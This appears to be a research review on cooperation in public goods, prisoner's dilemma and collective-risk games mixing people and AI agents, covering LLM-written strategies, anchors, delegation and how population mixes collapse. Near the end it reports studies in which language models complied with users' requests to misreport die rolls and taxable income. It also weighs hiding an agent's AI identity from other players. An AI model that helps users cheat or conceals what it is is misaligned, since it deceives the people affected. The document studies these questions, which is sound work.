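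Distrust doesn't explain why second players cooperated less with an AI than with a person, because they already knew that their partner had cooperated. They had also expected cooperation about equally often from an AI (83%) and from a person (79%). In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated with a human partner 49% of the time and with an AI 36%. Even among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI.

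To test whether people simply want to beat machines, Karpus and colleagues also used a stag hunt, a game in which a player who defects against a cooperative partner ends up ahead of the partner but worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation rates were similar with human partners (86%) and AI partners (80%). People seem to take advantage of a cooperative machine when they gain from it, not just to beat it.

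This behaviour may not be universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players returned a person's trust and 56% returned an AI's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was almost the same with both kinds of partner. The Japanese results don't rule out slightly less cooperation with AI, but the gap between human and AI partners in the trust game was significantly smaller than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

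Both sets of games lasted one round, allowed no conversation, and predated the widespread use of chatbots. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a setting closer to that of current AI agents. In it, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Most played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI.

| Partner | Chat | How often people cooperated |
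|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% |

With chat, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another person. The 8-point difference in the AI's favour was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three of the seven games. It could also have other causes, because Anwar and Georgalos ran the two conditions in different laboratories and gave people less time to chat with one another than with the AI. They didn't test people playing one another without chat, so we can't tell from the 49% whether there was a machine penalty in silent play.

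GPT-5.2 behaved much like a copying agent. It almost always opened by cooperating, and its later choices mostly fitted tit for tat. Without chat, people still took advantage of it at first, and the person defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down. But mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three, which suggests that some people learned that exploiting this partner didn't benefit them.

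People's strategies also differed by partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that when people could chat before every round, 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with another person, and that tit for tat was common only with human partners. These estimates are shaky because unconditional cooperation and tit for tat look identical until somebody defects, and fewer than one round in six followed a defection when people could chat with the AI.

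When group members can see who is labelled as AI, a penalty against those players can persist. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 Americans bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Every player was a person, but some were labelled as AI to the others. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. They joined deals in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human, but most of the gap came from their receiving less in the deals they did join. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds.

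Describing the AI as acting on a person's behalf barely changed the gap. An operator therefore can't count on getting an agent better treatment by explaining that somebody depends on its earnings.

The gap was also nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labelled human as when two were labelled AI. This complicates one explanation for the lack of a label effect in the public goods experiment, which is that a mostly human group protects the AI member. That explanation draws on a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty in groups where people believed all their partners were machines.

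The rules of the public goods game offer a simpler explanation. A bargainer can offer less to the AI and more to the other person, but someone who contributes less to a shared pot to exploit the AI takes just as much from each of the two people. If this is the reason, showing who gave what might have little effect by itself, and the penalty would return once members could choose their partners or target individuals. No experiment here varies these features one at a time.

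### What simulations add

Simulations can follow a population for thousands of rounds and vary the number of AI agents, which would be expensive to do with people. In most of them, players copy the behaviour of others who earn more, so the results depend on this assumption about how people learn.

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) compared agents that always contribute with agents that copy the player they are grouped with. Each player in their model has some probability of contributing, and players who earn more leave more descendants, who inherit similar probabilities. Adding agents that always contribute did not change the players' behaviour, because these agents do not affect how much a player loses by contributing.

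Copying agents change this calculation because a player who contributes also causes them to contribute. Hintze and Adami show that contributing pays when:

multiplier ≥ N ÷ (1 + share of copying agents × (N − 1))

Contributing at least breaks even for a player when marginal return × (1 + number of copying agents) ≥ 1. The marginal return is what each member receives per token contributed, and copying agents match the player's contribution. In the usual group of four with a marginal return of 0.4, a player gets back 0.8 tokens per token contributed with one copying agent and 1.2 with two, so two would be enough to make contributing pay even for a selfish player.

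This result depends on each agent immediately copying one particular player. An agent that copies the average of three people gives only a third of a token more when one of them gives an extra token. That person gets back about 0.53 tokens in total, so contributing the token is still a loss. The incentive is strongest when the agent plays with a single person. In a two-member game with a return of 0.75 per token, the person's token and the agent's matching token together return 1.5 tokens to the person.

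Generous agents also have no chance to act as an example in this model, because players never respond to what others contribute. Other simulations include that possibility. Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, studied bots that cooperate 90% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. Human players in the simulation compare their earnings with those of a randomly chosen player, who may be a bot, and copy that player with a probability of:

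1 ÷ (1 + e^(−imitation strength × earnings difference))

Imitation strength is how much a difference in earnings affects whether one player copies another. A player's chance of copying someone who earned 0.1 less is almost 50% at an imitation strength of 0.1, 27% at 10, and close to zero at 100. Players who imitate weakly mostly copy whatever they see most often, so adding cooperative bots spreads cooperation. Players who imitate strongly copy only those who earn more, and an unconditional cooperator earns less than a defector who meets the same partners.

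In a population where everyone could meet everyone, the bots raised cooperation when imitation was weak and had no lasting effect when it was strong. When players met only their neighbours on a grid and imitated strongly, the bots could reduce cooperation, probably because defectors next to a bot earn well at its expense and their neighbours then copy them. This harm disappeared in a version where players had a probability of cooperating but earned according to the action they took, so even the direction of the effect depends on this technical choice.

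Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared unconditional cooperators with agents that cooperate only with cooperators. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 1 and the partner gains 3. Against an unconditional agent, a person earns 1 more by defecting. Against a discriminating agent, a person earns 2 by cooperating and nothing by defecting. But a defector never sees a discriminating agent cooperate, so has no example to copy. They found that unconditional agents increased cooperation more than discriminating agents did when imitation was weak, and less when it was strong. Their main analysis assumed that the discriminating agent always knows what its partner is about to do, which a real agent would have to guess from past behaviour.

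These simulations don't establish which rule works with people, because nobody has measured how strongly people imitate higher earners in such mixed groups. Conditional cooperators in the laboratory also respond to what others contribute, and may not compare earnings. The simulations show that setting an example and providing an incentive are different ways of influencing people, and that a rule may be good at one and bad at the other.

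### Which rule to choose

Of the three rules, always contributing gives the group the highest total earnings, even if nobody responds. It can also benefit the principal if the game is long, the marginal return is high and people respond strongly. Showing individual contributions may help, since people who contributed consistently had some effect in Weber and Murnighan's groups, where members could see one another's choices.

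The risk of having an AI agent always contribute is that people learn the rule and take advantage of it. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on the 2021 exploitation experiments, says in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will use a robot selfishly if they realise it will cooperate no matter what. In a public goods game, people who know that the agent will contribute anyway have no reason to contribute in order to encourage it.

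Copying limits what the principal can lose and still rewards people for contributing. It suits small groups best, because each person then has more influence on the agent. It also needs a generous start, because an agent that opens low, or joins a group whose contributions have already collapsed, will keep contributions low by copying. For the incentive to work, people must know or discover that the agent copies them. Participants in the public goods experiment were not told the bot's rule and had little chance of working it out from group totals alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would respond to an announced copying rule.

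Never contributing earns the principal the most when the game is short or people barely respond to one another, but it leaves the rest of the group worse off. It is also riskier when individual contributions are visible, because people may react more strongly to one uncooperative member than to an equal fall in the group's average contribution. In a collective-risk game, contributing nothing more makes sense for the group as well once it has met the target.

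Whether to disclose that a member is an AI is a separate choice. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than people at getting partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when their partners knew they were bots. This is a reason to hide an agent's identity, but the label made little difference when people saw only group totals, and people who could talk to a disclosed AI cooperated with it most of the time. An operator therefore has good reason to try letting an agent talk to the other members before hiding its identity.

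## Checking groups in which many members are AI agents

In a group with many AI agents, the outcome depends largely on how the agents respond to one another, whereas in a group with only one, people still make most of the decisions. Copies of one model tend to react to the same news in the same way, so their mistakes add up, while people's would partly cancel out. Agents may also act too quickly for anyone to step in during play, which leaves testing beforehand as the main safeguard. If a selfish agent earns its users more than a cooperative one, other users are likely to switch to it, even if everyone ends up poorer as a result.

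### Strategies written in advance

Willis and colleagues designed their experiment around testing strategies before they are used. They asked three of the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy for a repeated game in plain English and then turn it into a computer program. In half of the requests they asked for a collective strategy or used a synonym such as "altruistic", and in the other half they asked for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 programs per instruction for each of three games. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, and after each round they received only the number of other members who had contributed. In the public goods game, each member either contributes a whole token or keeps it, and the pot doubles.

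Developers can read such programs before releasing them. For each model and instruction, Willis and colleagues published the program closest to the average of its set. GPT's collective program contributes in the first round, and then whenever at least half of the group contributed in the previous round. Its selfish program keeps its token in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it generally contributes when at least half of the other members have done so for two consecutive rounds, but after two bad rounds in a row it never contributes again.

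The table shows what happens when these two programs play each other in groups of four, worked out by hand.

| Collective members | Contributions, out of 80 | Each collective member earns | Each selfish member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 40 | – |
| 3 | 77 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 74 | 37 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 |

With two collective members, the selfish members start contributing in the third round. With only one, that member stops after the first round and nobody contributes again. Changing one user's instruction can therefore reduce the group's total from 74 contributions to 1.

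As more users choose the selfish program, cooperation fails more suddenly across large groups than across small ones, so large groups can look safe until shortly before nearly all of them fail. If 30% of users choose the selfish program and groups form at random, about 8% of groups of four have too few collective members to cooperate, and almost no groups of 64 do. If 60% choose it, 48% of groups of four and 93% of groups of 64 have too few.

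In the full experiment, which mixed hundreds of different programs, Claude's and GPT's public goods groups collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to about 40%. GPT groups with a selfish majority earned close to the lowest possible total. Gemini groups did well even when every program was selfish, apparently because many of Gemini's selfish programs started by contributing. Yet Gemini's collective programs were the least cooperative, contributing 39% of the time across every possible history of a short four-player game, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. A model's generosity under a collective instruction is therefore a poor guide to how well its groups will do when some members are selfish.

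The ranking changed in the other two games. In the collective-risk game, where half of the members must contribute, Claude groups did well with about 40% collective programs, GPT groups needed about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%. Groups with many more collective programs than that wasted contributions. The third game was a commons that is destroyed for good by a single round of heavy use by everyone. Gemini groups of four managed it well at every mix of instructions, so a test in small groups would not have shown that Gemini groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all the programs were collective.

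### How the agents that earn more spread

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users to find out which agents would become common. Each user had one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In each generation, every user's agent played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared earnings with one other user and could copy that user's model and instruction. The probability of copying followed the same formula as in the simulations by Si and colleagues, with an imitation strength of 1.

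Suppose two members of a group of four contributed in every round and the other two never did. The contributors would earn 1 token a round and the others 2. Willis and colleagues rescale earnings so that 0 is the least a member could earn (0.5 a round, for contributing alone) and 1 is the most (2.5, for keeping the token while the other three contribute). The contributors then score 0.25 and the others 0.75, a difference of 0.5. A contributor who compares earnings with a non-contributor copies the non-contributor with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. A non-contributor who makes the same comparison copies the contributor with a probability of 38%, and between equal earners the probability is 50%. The bias toward copying higher earners is mild, but the users made such comparisons for 2,000 generations.

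The next table shows the populations' final outcomes. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total earnings and 100% at the highest. In the public goods game, welfare equals the share of possible contributions that members made.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
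| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Commons | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games. The 23% for the collective-risk game is no better than the others, because a group of that size scores about 24% when nobody contributes. (The worst outcome is to fall one contributor short.)

Willis and colleagues attribute the partial rescue in groups of four to group selection. Some small groups happen to contain only collective agents, and these agents earn so much that other users copy them. Group selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the collective share in the public goods game stayed at 40% when each agent played 16 games instead of 4, which made a lucky group count for less.

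Another possible reason is that a user's choice between the two GPT programs is less likely to change what the selfish members do in a larger group. In a group of four with exactly one other collective member, a user earns 37 tokens with the collective program and 20.5 with the selfish one, because a second collective member gets the selfish members to contribute. In any other group of four, the user earns at most 1.5 tokens less with the collective program. If 40% of users are collective, the chance that a user's choice determines whether the selfish members contribute is 43% in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

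The effect of group size persisted when Willis and colleagues changed the imitation strength, although welfare levels changed. In public goods groups of 64, welfare was 19% at a strength of 0.25 and 1% at a strength of 4. The instructions in a population can be a poor guide to its welfare. In commons groups of four with strong imitation, only 12% of users kept a collective instruction, yet welfare was 94%. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish programs, which share the resource well in small groups.

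The simulation can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the incentive to contribute. Because the pot always doubles, members of large groups get back much less of what they contribute, and a large group with a higher return might do better. The simulated users also know what others earn, and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as showing which way competition pushes, and don't predict how fast.

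Huynh and colleagues likewise found that selection within a single group favours the lowest contributor. They cite a possible remedy from *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups. An operator who controls many agents could apply this by keeping the instructions of the most successful groups instead of those of the highest-earning agents.

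### Adding agents that always contribute

An operator could also try to keep a group cooperating by including a few unconditional contributors. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, using groups of ten built on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. None, one or two of the ten members were "anchors", simple programs that put everything they had into the pot in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the pot, which made the marginal return 0.3, and members carried their earnings into the next round.

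Without anchors, agents typically began by contributing about 55% of their tokens, and in the baseline condition this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose by about 1 percentage point a round. Showing each member's contribution instead of only the average helped about as much as one anchor.

This is somewhat better than the hand model predicts. With a slope of 0.8, the conditional cooperators in a group of ten would settle at 31% of their tokens with one anchor and at 47% with two. But the anchors don't seem to have made the other agents inherently more generous. Hu and colleagues asked each agent to predict the others' average contribution, and relative to these predictions, agents contributed about 4 points less when anchors were present.

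The effect mostly disappeared once the anchors were gone. After the tenth round, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, with no anchors and no record of past contributions, keeping only a summary of its own beliefs. Having played with anchors made no significant difference in this round. Contributions depended on the model instead. Gemini contributed a lot, DeepSeek about 4 of 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 very little. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 gave more after games with both two anchors and visible contributions. There were only three games per condition, so that result needs to be replicated.

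Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied without adopting a norm. But their test removed the anchors, the familiar group and the prospect of later rounds together, so an ordinary conditional cooperator might also have cut its contribution. No one has yet withdrawn the anchors, or hidden individual contributions, while the same group kept playing. Until someone does, an operator should plan to keep the anchors in place.

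Cooperative agents can even make others less cooperative. In *SODE*, five anonymous agents repeatedly played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. Either none or two of them had instructions to keep cooperating and forgive occasional defections. The table shows how the two cooperators changed the cooperation rate of the agents without such instructions.

| Model | Type | Change in the others' cooperation, percentage points |
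|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | −12 |

The other agents also influenced those told to keep cooperating. Agents with that instruction cooperated less in mixed groups than when all five had it, by 4 points for Qwen and 24 for Gemma. These are small models playing in pairs, and five models are too few to establish that reasoning explains the split. But the results give reason not to assume that a cooperative minority always helps.

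### Adding members that disrupt cooperation

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies groups in which some members promise to cooperate and then defect. Four agents, each based on a different model, played a version of the stag hunt for five rounds. Each member earned 10 points if all four cooperated. Otherwise, defectors earned 3 and cooperators earned nothing. The table shows how often the other members cooperated.

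| Disruptive members | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, defecting half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One, always defecting | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always defecting | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

Under the rules, a group with a constant defector could never earn the 10 points, but how quickly the others gave up depended on the agents. Most of the fall in cooperation came after a single betrayal. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents stopped cooperating for good, while Qwen and Llama agents usually tried again. The agents that stopped earned 2.4 points a round, and those that persisted earned 0.45. Stopping was sensible here because the group earned the 10 points only if everyone cooperated. The same reaction would do more harm in a public goods game, where every contribution still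 benefits the group.

The closest public goods evidence comes from Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Their groups of five played 20 rounds with a marginal return of 0.32. In groups of only Qwen Plus agents that couldn't communicate, no agent contributed anything. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and all of them could talk, the cooperation rate was 99.5%. In mixed groups that contained both Qwen and Grok 3, another low contributor, those two agents' contributions fell towards zero by the end.

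Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group of five can withstand one defector but not two. The comparison is loose, because the other members also differed between these groups, and the study's measure counts even a single token as cooperation. Still, the result fits other signs that a model's behaviour depends on the other agents in its group. Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, found that on one type of network, Gemma 3 agents cooperated 19% of the time among copies of themselves and 44% in groups of four different models.

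### Varying the number of agents among people

Experiments that vary the share of AI agents in a group of people are rare. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports one, but it uses a coordination problem, where nobody has to give anything up for the group, rather than a public good. Twenty drivers repeatedly choose between two identical roads, and a road's travel time rises from 20 minutes towards 100 as more of them take it. An even split gives the lowest average time, 60 minutes, and no driver can then gain by switching roads.

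Each day, all the drivers received the same message, which named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might now switch to it. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 Mini. The rows for 5, 10 and 15 agents each cover eight groups, and the first and last rows come from separate sessions.

| AI agents among 20 drivers | Average number on the busier road | People's time (minutes) | Agents' time (minutes) | Average time (minutes) |
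|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 11 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 12 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | 19 | – | 96 | 96 |

Nearly all the agents reasoned that others would switch, so they stayed on the crowded road. In groups with 15 agents, all 15 chose the same road in 80% of the rounds analysed. People learned to take the other road, doing so 65% of the time with 5 agents and 91% with 15. They apparently learned this from their travel times rather than from knowing who was in the group, since their average guess at the share of AI agents was between 63% and 69% whether the true share was 25% or 75%.

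With up to 10 agents, people could completely cancel out the agents' shared habit. With more than 10, too few people were left to balance traffic across the roads. With 15 agents, the agents' journeys took almost twice as long as the people's, a difference hidden by the group average. If the agents had been delegates, their principals would have borne the delays.

People here had a selfish reason to make up for the agents, because the road the agents avoided was faster. In a public goods game, making up for members who keep their tokens costs money, so an operator shouldn't expect the same help.

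Giving agents different information can keep them from all making the same choice. In groups of 20 agents with no people, the average journey took 71 minutes when all of them received the previous day's travel times and 95 minutes when all received the tip and warning. It took 65 minutes when 5 received the warning and 15 received the times. Changing the model or its settings was less reliable. Reasoning reduced crowding among GPT-5.4 Mini agents, but agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road with reasoning, even without the warning.

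### Raising the share step by step

These experiments suggest a procedure for finding the point at which cooperation collapses in a particular system.

1. Define collapse before the first run. One workable definition is that contributions over the last five rounds fall below half of what a fully collective group contributes.
2. Change one share at a time. First raise the share of agents while keeping their instructions the same, then hold that share steady and raise the share of selfish instructions. Use the group size and marginal return of the real system throughout.
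3. Begin with shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, then keep halving the interval in which collapse appears. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes such a search for the share of stubborn agents that overturns a convention in half of all runs, with 200 runs at each share. At that halfway point, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 runs and 11 with 20.
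4. Calculate what would happen if the remaining members didn't react, and compare it with the result. In a five-agent game in *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), the experimenters corrupted some agents by reversing their choices. The group's success rate fell from 97% with one corrupted agent to 12% with four. Judged by the choices before the reversal, it fell only to 78%, so most of the apparent tipping point was arithmetic.
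5. Record contributions and earnings separately for people, for each model and for each instruction.
6. At each share, work out whether one more user would gain by switching to the selfish instruction. If so, the share is likely to rise by itself, and a mix that works today may not last.
7. Repeat the runs near the point of collapse with other models, wordings and shared messages, in case the result depends on one habit that all the copies have.
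8. Lower the share again during play, and separately try removing any anchors. GPT's typical selfish program never contributes again after two bad rounds, so a group of such agents would stay collapsed even after the mix improved. If cooperation doesn't return, the operator needs a wider safety margin and a way to restart the agents.

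## Delegating contributions to an agent, or taking its advice

People who play a repeated public goods game themselves can change their minds every round, whereas people who give an agent its contribution rule beforehand can't change it until the game ends. Economists call this restriction commitment. It can protect a group from angry reactions to one bad round, but it also stops people from correcting a poor rule. An agent that only gives advice leaves the decision to the person, so it helps only if its advice is good and the person follows it.

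### Deciding in advance how to react

Suppose four people each contribute 10 tokens and always match what the other three gave on average in the previous round. In round three, one of them contributes nothing by mistake. The others see an average of 6.7 and drop to 6.7 in the next round. Contributions eventually settle at 7.5 tokens each, a quarter less than before the mistake. If somebody is angry enough to stop contributing altogether, the group does even worse.

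Delegation can help because people decide how to react to a bad round before it happens, while they are calm, and can't change their minds when it does. Giving the agent the same matching rule wouldn't help, because the agent would match the mistake too.

People may behave more fairly when they decide in advance what to do, even without an agent. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. People behaved just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in every situation, with no mention of programming an agent.

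### A contribution schedule is already an instruction

In the strategy method, people make this kind of decision in advance. To turn a contribution schedule into complete instructions for an agent, they only need to add an opening contribution, because the first round has no previous round to respond to. Here is an example for the usual four-member game.

| Situation | The agent contributes |
|---|---|
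| First round | 10 |
| The others averaged 0 to 4 in the last round | 2 |
| The others averaged 5 to 14 | 10 |
| The others averaged 15 to 20 | 16 |

Four agents with this schedule contribute 10 tokens each and return to 10 immediately after one of them misses a round. If one member is a permanent free rider, the other three continue to give 10 and earn 22 tokens each per round, more than the 20 they would earn if no one contributed. If two members are free riders, the other two would earn only 18 each by giving 10, and under the schedule they drop to 2. A principal can work out these outcomes before the game and change any entry they dislike.

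An instruction such as "do well for me" leaves these decisions to the model. In the hand model, a copying agent and a free-riding one earned the principal the same over ten rounds, but each other member earned 30 more tokens with the copying agent. An agent told only to do well for its principal therefore has no reason to prefer either rule. Different models may interpret the same goal differently, as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 did when Huynh and colleagues told them only their own cash mattered.

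### Delegation in the collective-risk game

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation at a 90% risk in the six-player collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues later used for language models. Each player has 40 units, and the group must contribute a total of 120.

In one treatment, 90 participants, mostly university students, each chose one of five simple agents, identified only by letters. Three contributed a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units every round. Another contributed only if the other five players had given at least 10 units in total in the previous round, which is an equal share of 2 each. The fifth contributed only if they had given 10 or less. In a second treatment, 48 participants programmed an agent by setting its opening contribution, a threshold, and what it would give when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change their agent during the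 game. In the first treatment, every agent stopped contributing once the group reached the target.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents chosen from a menu | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents programmed by participants | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

The difference is promising, but it is based on few groups. Together, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups whose members played for themselves. A gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in five. Those 12 groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the experimenters had not randomly assigned participants to delegate or to play for themselves.

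When participants had to spell out what their agent should do, about 41% programmed it to give more when the others gave less. Another 31% had it give 2 in every round, and only 10% had it give more when the others gave more. Compensating for low contributors is the opposite of conditional cooperation, but it makes sense when a shortfall can cost everyone their money. A schedule that someone filled in for the ordinary public goods game would therefore be a poor instruction for an agent in a collective-risk game.

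Most participants who chose from the menu said they wanted the group to succeed, according to the study's preprint (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*). This isn't strong evidence of generosity, because the risk was so high that the group's success was also in their own interest.

Earnings were more unequal with delegation than when people played for themselves. For example, a group can reach the target with three agents that always give 4 and three that always give 0, but the principals of the first three then keep nothing and the others keep 40 units each. People playing for themselves could have given less once they saw that others were giving nothing.

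Afterwards, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had programmed their agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the menu. Han and colleagues suggest that the inequality may explain the general reluctance to delegate.

The results from mixed groups give little reason to expect delegates to improve the behaviour of people who play for themselves. The experimenters took the agents from successful groups in the programming treatment, yet the mixed groups succeeded about as often as groups of six people. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people believed that the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. Other members may therefore blame a principal's agent for a failure it did not cause.

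### When people can revise their agent's program

If delegation works because people cannot change course, the benefit might disappear once they can. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each person started with 40 units, and each group had to contribute 80 over ten rounds or face a 50% risk of loss. The same groups then played a second game, which they had not been told about in advance. People who had delegated could reprogram their agents before it began.

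Each program consisted of an opening contribution and a contribution schedule. Participants also chose a running total at which the agent would switch to a second schedule, so the agent could behave differently as the group approached the target. Only 10 to 14% of participants ignored the others' contributions in their first schedule, giving the same response to every average.

This time, delegating did not make groups more successful. When people could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round, 91% of groups playing for themselves reached the target in each game, compared with about half of the delegating groups. When the only choices were 0, 2 and 4, delegating groups contributed more than groups playing for themselves but were not significantly more successful.

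The delegating groups often ended above or below the 80-unit target. With three choices, they contributed 92 units on average in the first game and almost exactly 80 in the second. But many groups can fall just short even when the average is 80, and a small shortfall is expensive. If a group of four contributes 80 units equally, each member keeps 20. If it contributes 78, each has 20.5 left but a 50% chance of losing it, so each can expect only 10.25. People playing for themselves can notice a gap and fill it in the last few rounds, while an agent can do so only if its instructions cover that case.

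Delegation did seem to change how people reacted to failure. People whose agents had been in a failed group increased their contributions in the second game compared with those whose agents had been in a successful one. When people played for themselves, failed groups contributed less in the second game than successful ones, as if they had given up, though only seven of these groups had failed.

Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who plan ahead may stay calmer, or may see a low contribution as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from delegation itself, because people who delegated could see between games how the other members had programmed their agents, while those playing for themselves had no equivalent information about one another's intentions. Someone who learns that a low contributor had meant to cooperate has good reason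 to be forgiving.

It isn't clear why delegation seemed to help in only one of the two experiments, because they differed in group size, risk and the choices available. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare the mistake of choosing a poor agent with the mistakes people make while playing directly. Han and colleagues regard the model as a tentative explanation of why delegation succeeded in the earlier experiment. The later experiment shows that playing directly also has an advantage, because people can correct their own and others' mistakes as they go.

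### Vague instructions and dishonesty

In both collective-risk experiments, people who delegated had to choose specific behaviour or state it in numbers. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared explicit instructions with vaguer ones. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them. The table combines the results of two studies with about 1,400 participants in total.

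| Method | What the participant specified | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Each report | 95% |
| Rules | The number to report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training data | One of three sets of examples, from honest to fully dishonest | 50% |
| Goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine exactly how. Someone who only turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that the machine chose the method, whereas writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" is clearly asking for a lie.

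The last row partly reflects how the experimenters defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so 14% of people would have qualified if everyone had chosen at random. But the main findings also held when the experimenters compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. Vagueness is harder to blame for the drop from 95% to 75%, since the rules were completely explicit. Explicit instructions seem to limit dishonest delegation but not prevent it.

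In a third study, 390 people wrote plain-English instructions for a language model or another person to follow in a die task. By their own account, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person. In this task and a similar one about reporting income for tax, people told to cheat fully did so about 25 to 40% of the time, even though complying earned them more. The four language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

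These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Adding a warning usually reduced compliance. The most effective warning was a direct ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less effective.

Cheating in these tasks differs from free riding. A participant who lied about a die roll earned more for certain and did not harm the other participants, while a free rider in a high-risk collective-risk game endangers their own earnings. Results for the ordinary public goods game, where keeping everything always pays the individual more, could therefore be closer to those for the die task. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber that raises a similar concern about delegation between people.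 Participants who delegated a decision about giving money away tended to choose the agents who gave the least. None of these experiments compared explicit and vague instructions in a public goods game, but together they give good reason to ask principals for a contribution schedule instead of offering them a dial.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates compared

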